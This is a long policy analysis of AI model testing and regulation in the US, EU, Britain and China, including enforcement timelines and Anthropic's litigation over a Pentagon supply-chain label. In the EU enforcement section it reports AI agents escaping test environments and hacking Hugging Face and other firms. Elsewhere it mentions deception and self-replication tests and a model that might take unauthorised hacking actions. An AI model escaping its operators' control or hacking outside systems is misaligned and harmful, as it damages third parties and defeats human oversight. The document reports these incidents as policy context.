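The G20 works by consensus, and the United States is a member. In September Burnham told the United Nations that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards. Hours earlier Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported. If Burnham waits for an agreement, Trump will have a good deal of influence over when Britain gets an AI law.

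### What the EU requires of developers

In the EU, the law came before the testing. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the member governments amended it heavily and adopted it in 2024. Since 2 August 2025, the Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied to developers that offer such models in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere.

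The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's unfinished reporting rule. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission that its model meets the threshold, and may argue that the model isn't dangerous enough to qualify. The Commission can also add a less heavily trained model to the list. Developers of these models must:

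- evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards,
- assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU,
- report serious incidents without undue delay, and
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

The Act is binding, but a developer still doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. In that respect it is milder than the officially voluntary process OpenAI went through for GPT-5.6.

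#### The code of practice

The duties are general, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice explaining how to meet them, which was published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. This is broader than the hacking benchmark in EO 14409. A company that follows the chapter writes a report on each model's risks and safeguards and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

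Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance another way. A company considering refusal can look up the consequences, which developers in Washington could not do in June 2026.

#### The Commission's powers and the first cases

These duties applied for a year without penalties before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher,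 so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

The first test of these powers concerns the AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the AI Office's inquiries in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December, and that formal investigations could open that month into agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms.

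Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies' best argument is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That exclusion seems not to apply if an agent ran on a model that the company was already selling in Europe. It also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", though a company could answer that it meant to test in a simulation and reached real systems by accident. A court might well read the text that way, though it would be odd if a company escaped a safety law because it hadn't intended its test to be dangerous.

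### Where politics enters in Brussels

The AI Office answers to the 27 EU commissioners rather than operating as an independent agency. Each member government nominates one commissioner, and the commissioners also propose the EU's laws and negotiate its trade deals. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, but commissioners can hardly ignore those governments. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. When commissioners decide whether to fine OpenAI, they therefore also have to consider what a fine might cost European carmakers in tariffs. No public evidence shows that this has delayed the present cases.

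National leaders have pressed for weaker rules from the beginning. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties on general-purpose models with self-regulation through codes of conduct. France and Germany had promising developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The final rules kept the binding duties but added a code of practice.

Changes to the Act's timetable illustrate this pressure. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2025, after dozens of European companies had asked for a pause, a Commission spokesman said there would be no delay. On 18 November France and Germany called for a 12-month delay. The next day the Commission proposed postponing these rules by up to 16 months, to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by up to a year,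 to August 2028.

The Commission abandoned a firm public position in less than five months, while France and Germany, two of the largest member states, and much of European industry were pushing for the same change. The two governments didn't simply dictate the decision. Drafts had leaked before their announcement, and the technical standards that companies needed were late, which was a respectable reason to wait.

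To make the change, the Commission had to propose an amending law, which Parliament and the governments then negotiated partly in public. In May 2026, their negotiators agreed on fixed dates. Trump's Commerce Department, by contrast, had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule by issuing a press release. The postponement didn't change the rules for AI models, so the Commission received its enforcement powers on the planned date.

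The Commission has more freedom over enforcement. It has no deadline for opening a formal investigation, and it can settle for a company's promises. If political pressure does weaken the rules on AI models, it will probably do so through enforcement, because outsiders have little to examine when officials never open a case.

### China's security assessment

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a company to carry out a security assessment before launch, and to file details of its algorithm, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers almost any chatbot offered to the public, but not models that a company uses only internally.

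The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, is both a state regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Xi therefore doesn't need an informal reporting line like the one between CAISI and the White House.

The company first tests its own service. It sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial branch of the regulator, whose officials try the service themselves. The national regulator makes the final decision and publishes the names of the services that pass. By the end of 2024, 302 services had passed. A service built on a model that has already passed can use a simpler local registration.

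In practice, "filing" works like a licence rather than a notification. Baidu had been offering its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to a limited group since March 2023. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, after the authorities cleared it and several competitors' products.

#### What the assessment looks for

A Chinese technical document from February 2024 set out the tests, and the national standard that replaced it in November 2025 takes much the same approach. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including content that undermines state power or national unity. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

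| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test includes questions about China's political system and history. The chatbot has to give acceptable answers to them, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse all political questions.

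These pass marks suit offensive content better than dangerous abilities. A chatbot could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but a model that gave usable help with a biological weapon one time in ten would be extremely dangerous. None of the 31 risks directly covers the ability to break into networks or a model escaping its operators' control.

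#### Frontier risks in 2025 and 2026

Chinese authorities have since paid more attention to those dangers. In September 2025 a national standards committee, under the regulator's guidance, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The framework is guidance and the law makes a general commitment, and neither sets a test that a frontier model must pass.

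In China, the most detailed testing comes from research bodies. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. The laboratory also tested recent models for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, deception and self-replication, though a poor result would not automatically have stopped a launch. It found that no model had crossed its "red lines", but several had reached the level at which it recommends stronger precautions.

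The 2023 measures also leave a gap for open models. They cover services offered to the public in China, so a company that only publishes a model's weights for download may not need to file anything. Yet many Chinese models reach users abroad, including people who might misuse them, through open weights.

#### Growth and control in the same system

Chinese officials also have to balance innovation and safety. The regulator published a draft of the measures for comment in April 2023. The draft would have required companies to ensure that generated content was true and accurate, which no developer could have done. The final version, which the regulator issued three months later with six other government bodies, including the economic planning agency, required only that companies take effective steps to improve accuracy. It also exempted services that weren't open to the public.

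So consultation can improve a rule even where the executive faces little outside control, but companies have no realistic way to resist a decision. Chinese law allows them to appeal to a higher authority or sue the government, but large technology companies hardly ever sue this regulator. When it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in 2022 for breaking data laws, Didi publicly accepted the penalty and thanked the authorities.

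### What is particular to the American presidency

In all four systems, the main official body that examines AI models is part of the executive or answers to it. Leaders can change that body's instructions more easily than they can change the law. Neither a parliamentary majority nor a detailed statute has prevented this executive control.

Secrecy about the standard is much less common. Anyone can look up the EU's computing threshold or China's pass marks, whereas the threshold in EO 14409 is classified. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a hacking test is easier to abuse than a list of forbidden topics. But the British institute has publicly described a demanding hacking test, so a government can evidently reveal a good deal about its methods without giving attackers much help.

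The American president's most unusual advantage is his influence over companies that other governments depend on. The EU can keep a model out of Europe, and China can keep one away from the Chinese public, but American executive actions have had effects abroad. A White House request delayed testing in another country, and in June a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. The same actions would have had far less effect if they had come from the president of a country without leading AI developers.

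| | Legal basis | Who decides | Publication | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Agreements with developers; no AI statute, though a cyber bill may add powers | Developers decide whether to submit and release a model; the institute chooses its tests | The institute publishes selected results, including on named American models | Little to appeal against, since results don't bind developers |
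| European Union | The AI Act of 2024, with a voluntary code of practice | The Commission, through its AI Office | The law and code are public; developers' full risk reports generally aren't | EU courts, which can cancel or change a fine |
| China | The 2023 measures, based on cybersecurity and data laws | The Cyberspace Administration, after a provincial review | The rules and the list of approved services are public; test results aren't | Possible in law, but companies rarely try |
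| United States | EO 14409 and agreements for testing; export law for binding restrictions | The National Security Agency's director on coverage; the commerce secretary and White House staff on restrictions and requests | The order is public; the threshold and framework aren't, and recent reports mostly cover Chinese models | None under the order; only narrow routes against export controls |

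## Effects on the timing of tests, releases and rules

Governments can delay products, laws and test results, and each kind of delay harms different people. A White House request delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days. The European Union took more than five years to get from a proposed AI law to enforceable powers over AI models.

When a model comes out late, its developer loses sales and its customers have to wait. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that the restrictions of June 2026 were "hugely bearish" for investors, who may value a laboratory less if officials can hold back its best product. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, lost access to GPT-5.6 after testing it and wrote that he "quickly started to go insane without it", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The delay benefits rival developers and people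 whom criminals would have used the model to attack.

When test results come late, people have to make decisions without them. Anthropic published its full comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models 18 days after officials had forced the model offline, and the delay hurt customers who had lost access to it. The public can wait much longer for results. Britain's AI Security Institute published its Zero Energy result for GPT-6 Astra on 1 December, 89 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. The institute may have warned OpenAI and ministers earlier, but outsiders such as hospital security teams had to wait for the report.

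The harm from a late rule is spread across more people. The public goes without protection, careful developers compete with careless ones, and companies plan without knowing what the law will require. These losses are harder to count than two weeks of missed sales.

When Trump cut the review period from 90 days to 30, he allowed companies to release models sooner, but any test that takes 60 days will now finish after the model is public.

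### Six intervals

| From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Biden signs EO 14110, 30 October 2023 | Commerce proposes its reporting rule, 11 September 2024 | 317 days |
| Trump signs EO 14409, 2 June 2026 | Officials finish the voluntary framework, by 1 August 2026 | At most 60 days |
| Commerce restricts Anthropic's models, 12 June 2026 | Mythos 5 returns for some US organisations, 26 June 2026 | 14 days |
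| Commerce restricts Anthropic's models, 12 June 2026 | Fable 5 returns for everyone, 1 July 2026 | 19 days |
| OpenAI previews GPT-5.6, 26 June 2026 | General release, 9 July 2026 | 13 days |
| Commission proposes the EU AI Act, 21 April 2021 | Commission can enforce the Act's rules on models, 2 August 2026 | 5 years and 3 months |

The 60 days for EO 14409 covered only the writing of the framework. On 3 August the White House wouldn't tell Axios when companies would start using it, and in September officials were still working out how to put it into practice. Commerce took five times as long to produce a proposal, but that proposal would have become binding.

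The European figure overstates how long lawmaking took. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added after ChatGPT appeared. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, a little over three years after the proposal. Lawmakers deliberately gave developers of these models two more years before the Commission could fine them.

The restrictions on Anthropic lasted longer for some users than the table suggests. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to foreign partners. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company warned that recalling models over such a narrow flaw would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials treated every developer the same way. If Anthropic was right that no developer can prevent every such flaw, the interruption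 was short only because officials didn't consistently recall models over them.

### How long American rules take

Many legal scholars believe that American rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many demands that agencies can hardly finish a rule. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) checked this against the rules proposed between 1950 and 1990 by the Interior Department, which manages federal land and wildlife.

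Up to 1975, the department finished about 80% of its proposed rules within 200 days and 90% within a year. After 1975, it finished only 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and took about two years to finish 90%. Even so, fewer than 1% took five years or more. Some of the extra time went into explaining decisions. The average final rule from the National Park Service, part of the department, grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because officials had started to answer public comments properly.

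The same researchers found a similar pace in a study of agencies across the government. The median time from proposal to final rule was twelve months in records that began in 1983, according to The Regulatory Review's *Scholars laud rulemaking’s efficiency*.

An AI testing rule would probably take longer than the typical Interior Department rule. The department's wildlife agency finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year, but it finished fewer than 60% of its Endangered Species Act rules in that time. Those rules often involve complicated science and political fights, and a rule about dangerous AI models would involve both. These figures leave out the time officials spend drafting a proposal and any rule they never proposed because they expected too much trouble.

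Estimates of how long the most expensive rules take differ widely. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that believes agencies regulate too easily, examined 361 rules from 2005 to 2014 that each affected the economy by at least $100 million. Its *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a median of 401 days from the first official notice to the final rule. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stronger regulation, calculated an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules and 3.8 years for those finished in 2016, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen: Rules to protect workers have experienced ‘historic’ delays*.

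The difference arises partly because 40 of Cato's 361 rules took more than five years, and such cases raise an average a lot but barely move a median. For an administration planning a rule, the spread matters more than either figure. Obama's officials finished 61 major rules under two new laws, on health insurance and finance, in just over two years because the White House wanted them quickly. But expensive rules that began with an extra round of public consultation took 4.4 years on average, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*.

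These figures help to explain why Biden's reporting rule failed. Commerce proposed it only 131 days before Trump took office, and finishing a rule in that time would have been fast even for the Interior Department. Even if Commerce had proposed the rule on 26 January 2024, the day it sent companies its survey, the median twelve months would have ended six days after Trump's inauguration. Biden signed the order with less than 15 months of his term left, so he needed a much faster rulemaking than usual.

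### Reviewing a new model every 16 days

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. The releases were therefore about 16 days apart on average.

Suppose that the government had reviewed each model for the full 30 days that EO 14409 allows. The average number under review equals the length of a review divided by the time between models:

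30 ÷ 16 ≈ 1.9

Testers would have had two Google models to examine for 14 days out of every 16, and one model for the other two days.

This assumes that EO 14409 covers every model, which is unlikely. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said officials had agreed to review only models with big jumps in hacking ability. If one Google model in four qualified, Google would release a covered model about every 65 days, and testers would have a model to examine less than half the time.

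The workload grows quickly as more companies take part. Five developers had signed testing agreements with CAISI by May 2026. If all five matched Google's pace and the order covered every model, the government would be reviewing about nine models at once. At an assumed cost of $250,000 each, CAISI's budget of $10 million a year would pay for 40 specialists, or about four per model, with nothing left for computing. The National Security Agency has its own testers but doesn't publish how many.

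Recruitment has also been slow. In EO 14409, Trump told the government's personnel office to hire more cyber specialists through the US Tech Force, a programme that had started the previous December. The programme had hired only 10 people by June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Under the voluntary system, a company can release its model when the 30 days are over, whether or not the testers have finished, so a shortage of testers would lead to less thorough tests more than to later releases. If companies had to wait for a full review, a shortage would create a queue. With one team reviewing Google's models one at a time, the fourth model would wait 42 days before its review started.

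Officials also have to decide how to handle updates to existing models. Requiring a 30-day review of every change would delay repairs. In June, within 18 days of the directive, Anthropic trained a new safeguard for Fable 5 and government scientists tested it. A full review would have kept the model offline for longer. But if officials ignore updates, a developer could add a good deal of hacking ability in small steps. They could address this by retesting a model once its score has risen by a set amount since its last full review. Outsiders don't know whether the unpublished framework includes anything like this.

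### Delays that companies chose

Developers themselves caused the longest recent delays to American models. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after safety tests. It published the safety document for the next version, GPT-6.2, on 17 November. Customers therefore waited an extra two and a half to seven weeks for a new model, depending on the planned October date.

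On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's latest model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said that without better safeguards the model was more likely to help criminals or take unauthorised actions, such as hacking. He may extend the delay in January if the company hasn't made enough progress.

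This lasts 42 days, more than three times as long as the government's hold on GPT-5.6. It also goes further than a review under EO 14409, because Anthropic is limiting its own employees' use of the model. That limit matters for accidents like those of the summer, which happened during testing. Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train the next one.

Whether government review would add to such a delay depends on when the review starts. If a company needs 42 days to improve its safeguards and a government wants 30 days to review the model, the release would be 72 days away if the government waited for the company to finish, but only 42 if both worked at the same time.

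Testing would probably overlap partly with development. Testers can measure what a model can do without safeguards while the company is still building them, but they can't test the safeguards until they exist, so some of the work has to come at the end. The government reportedly prefers to test nearly finished models, which makes overlap harder.

The government's review of GPT-5.6 came mostly at the end. Before the limited preview began, OpenAI had spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The government's review added 13 days, though OpenAI might have phased the release to some extent anyway. The extra time may have been useful, since OpenAI made changes during the talks, and Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive".

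A government review might also replace a company's own precautions. A developer under commercial pressure could cut its tests short and rely on officials to catch what it missed. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards before it launched Fable 5, which American and British officials were also testing. This is only one company's example, from before officials had restricted any release.

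Review could make it easier for companies to be careful. A developer that waits alone risks losing customers, and Google would release two or three models during Anthropic's six-week delay if it kept up its autumn pace. Amodei said Anthropic wouldn't stand by while competitors overtook it, and presented the delay as a way to get other companies to call for a larger halt. He also suggested a law that would let the government's testing centre decide when developers must pause. If every leading company had to wait the same time, none would lose much by being cautious. The restrictions of June 2026 had nearly the opposite effect, because they held back one company at a time while its rivals kept selling.

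### Whether executive action lasts

Some executive orders don't outlast the president who signed them. In April 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they didn't have to join a union. Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. Each reversal came within weeks of a change of party in the White House. Biden's AI order was also revoked soon after a change of party, 448 days after he signed it.

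*Executive action that lasts*, a statistical study of nearly 6,500 US executive orders issued between 1937 and January 2021, found that presidents had revoked about a quarter of them. An order had about an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. That chance was roughly 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party.

EO 14409 is more vulnerable to revocation than most executive orders. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) argued that presidents sign more moderate orders when the other party controls Congress, and that those orders last longer. Trump signed EO 14409 while Republicans controlled both chambers. The order also mainly sets up procedures, and a president can cancel a procedure more easily than reverse a transfer of property or staff. In the larger study, presidents had revoked 30% of orders that were easy to undo, compared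 with 21% of those whose effects were hard to reverse.

An order's effects can outlast the order. In 2015 Obama recalled some military equipment, such as tracked armoured vehicles, from local police forces. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but the police didn't get the equipment back. The military had already scrapped much of it, and in Michigan the vehicles had ended up as targets at a National Guard site. Similarly, if a bank uses early access under EO 14409 to find and repair a flaw, the repair will remain even if the next president cancels the programme. An order can also remain formally in force but do nothing because officials have stopped carrying it out. The study counted only formal revocations, so it probably overstates how long policies last in practice.

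Trump's administration has changed course on AI policy much faster than any successor could. It cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30 in the 12 days between the cancelled signing and the actual one. It lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days and reversed its position on British testing within 17 days of the first public report. Some of this flexibility is useful, because an emergency restriction should end when the emergency does. But a British official who planned a month of tests in September couldn't have known whether the models would arrive.

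Defenders of executive action can reply that laws and regulations don't guarantee stability either. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months before they began to apply. Colorado's legislature delayed the start of the state's AI law from February to June 2026. Biden's Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and 118 days later Trump's Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, so most of its requirements never applied in practice.

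These examples show that a law can be as fragile as an order when a government no longer wants it. European companies had more warning than American chip exporters. They could follow about six months of negotiations between the Commission's proposal and the agreement on new dates. Two days before most American exporters had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, they learned that Commerce wouldn't enforce it. By then, a careful company would already have paid for its preparations.

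## Who checks the executive

Anthropic got its models back in June 2026 because the administration changed its mind, and not because a court or Congress had intervened.

Officials are accountable for a decision if they must disclose it and give reasons for it, and if someone else can correct them. Independent testing doesn't ensure this, since a commerce secretary can receive an honest test result without having to explain what he does next. Howard Lutnick's June letter, for example, gave Anthropic no details of the danger.

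### Who could sue

Federal courts only hear cases from people with "standing", meaning that the defendant has caused them a concrete injury that a court can remedy. Most suits against an agency must also challenge a final decision, one that ends the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences.

OpenAI lost 13 days of full sales of GPT-5.6, which is a legal injury, but it had agreed to the government's request for a delay, and there is no known written decision for a judge to review. Its customers would have a weaker case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that social media users lacked standing to sue officials who had pressed platforms to remove misinformation, largely because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. OpenAI also gave its own reason for phasing the release, so a customer would struggle to prove that the government had caused the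 wait.

Lutnick's letter, a written directive from a cabinet secretary, clearly harmed Anthropic. The main obstacle to challenging it was the law that exempts export controls from most court review. Another was that the controls lasted only 18 days. Judges can continue with a case after the dispute has ended if the same thing is likely to happen again and would always be over too soon to litigate. Anthropic could have argued that this exception applied, because the Commerce Department kept its power to withdraw access.

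Suppose the National Security Agency wrongly decides that a model falls below its secret threshold, and criminals then use the model against a hospital that never got early access. To sue, the hospital would have to discover the mistake and prove that early access would have helped. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists who feared secret surveillance lost because they couldn't show that it was happening to them. A security company that officials had kept off a partner list might have a stronger case, since it could lose customers to a rival with early access. But it would have to show that officials, not the developer, had excluded it.

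A plaintiff with standing may still not get the evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The government said that releasing it would endanger national security, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed almost nothing about the secret equipment on board.

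The model-testing framework that officials finished in August 2026 is a better target for a records request because it isn't classified. Anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act and, if an agency refuses, can sue without showing any injury beyond the refusal. The agency could still withhold trade secrets, and such requests often take months or years.

### Anthropic's case over the "supply chain risk" label

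The fullest test so far of the courts as a check on the executive concerns a military contract. It matters for model releases because it shows what can happen to a developer that refuses a demand from the administration.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. From the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the company refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to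 make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused, and in a social media post on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that the company would get the label and that no business working with the military could have commercial dealings with it. Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract, set out the justification afterwards in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Anthropic about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

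Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers. Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in San Francisco, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argued that officials were punishing it for its views, had skipped required procedures and had exceeded their legal powers.

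#### The ruling in California

CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported that Judge Rita Lin blocked the label and Trump's ban in late March while the San Francisco case continued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the statute in her case, section 3252 of title 10, covers an "adversary" who might secretly sabotage a system, whereas Anthropic had openly argued about contract terms.

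The government said that Hegseth's post banning business with Anthropic wasn't a final decision, and conceded that he had no power to issue such a ban. Judge Lin reviewed it anyway, because Hegseth had told companies what to do with immediate effect and the Pentagon could quietly stop hiring any that disobeyed. She reasoned that review would have no purpose if agencies could avoid it by acting without legal authority. Another judge might extend this reasoning to a phone call from the White House. But Hegseth had clearly given an order, whereas officials described their dealings with OpenAI as voluntary.

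The case also exposed a weak claim by Michael, who told the court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and Michael did not repeat the claim in his next statement a week later.

Anthropic lost one important argument about presidential power. It said Trump had no constitutional authority to order all agencies to drop its products, much as Truman had none to seize steel mills. Lin thought the company had done too little to prove this. Her ruling also leaves the Pentagon free to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from someone else.

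#### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other label, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges interfering with the military's AI supply during a conflict. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that the same is true of every developer's models.

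On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account of the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, read the 2018 procurement law as covering the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the government needs. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, so a future version might refuse tasks that the Pentagon considers lawful. The Pentagon couldn't avoid this by keeping an old version forever, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

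Katsas found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. He also found that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had later put its case to Hegseth, who rejected it in June.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" required deception because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. She seems right about the consequences. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so under Katsas's reading any developer could count as a risk if officials disliked one of its limits. The majority's best reply is that the label restricts only government supply, and a company can still sell to everyone else.

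Others criticised the ruling on similar grounds. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the court relied on a dictionary for key points, although the congressional record suggests lawmakers had different threats in mind. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, said in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left contractors more uncertain.

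#### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 law, while the California ruling sets aside the other label and the wider bans. Both rulings could face years of appeals.

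Anthropic won temporary protection in California less than three weeks after suing, about as long as the June export controls lasted. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to deny emergency relief. The main rulings came after 171 and 200 days. Anthropic could afford to wait and had good reason to fight, since it estimated the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A small developer might give in long before a ruling.

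### Letters and bills in Congress

Any member of Congress can ask the administration for an explanation. A committee can subpoena documents and testimony, but this usually needs support from the majority party, which in 2026 was Trump's.

Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the unpublished August framework, according to the Center for American Progress. The framework stayed unpublished, and in mid-October Conner was still asking who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The interruption of British testing in September had shown that the second question mattered in practice. Senator Ted Budd's June letter about CAISI's halted publications may have had more effect. The centre was publishing again three weeks later, though nothing shows that the letter was the cause.

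Even a legal duty to inform Congress may not produce much oversight. Section 3252 requires the defense secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures the Pentagon considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical notices that discussed no alternatives. Congress didn't ask for more, and only a lawsuit by Anthropic established that the notices were inadequate.

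The Center for American Progress wanted hearings on the June restrictions, in the next Congress if this one wouldn't hold them. It described two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with the risks of frontier models and the president's power over them. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A president can also veto a bill that limits his power, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Lawmakers would probably have to offer something in return for his signature, such as clear legal authority to stop a dangerous release.

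### The argument for secrecy

The argument for keeping the threshold in EO 14409 secret has three premises, and its weakness is how much else officials want to keep secret.

The argument for secrecy depends on the assumption that publication would help attackers or rivals. This is convincing for the test tasks, since developers could train models to fail them and foreign spies could study them. A general description of the criteria reveals much less. For example, knowing that a model meets the criteria if it can break into a defended network unaided doesn't help anyone break into a network.

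The argument also holds only if attackers have no other way of finding out. They can test any public model themselves, but they can't easily reconstruct the exact American tasks and scores, so those are still worth protecting.

Defenders of the present system have to show that the rest of the process needs the same secrecy. That need seems doubtful, since officials have already explained the framework to more than ten companies.

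### The argument for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure worry about favouritism, demands about content, and mistakes.

The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example of favouritism in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. This would require officials to have influence over access, a motive to abuse it and a good chance of avoiding detection. Their influence is well documented, and Lin's ruling is evidence that this administration has punished a company for its opinions. But nobody has shown that officials chose an AI partner for political reasons. Disclosure might not deter them, since Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic in public. Their public statements did help the company win in California, where Lin used them as evidence of retaliation.

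Loesel (2026) explains in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* how a safety review could turn into control over content. Officials can ask for concessions because a developer earns nothing from a model until they approve it. They might begin by asking for protections against cyber weapons, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel points to China, where a light registration system became a licence with political conditions.

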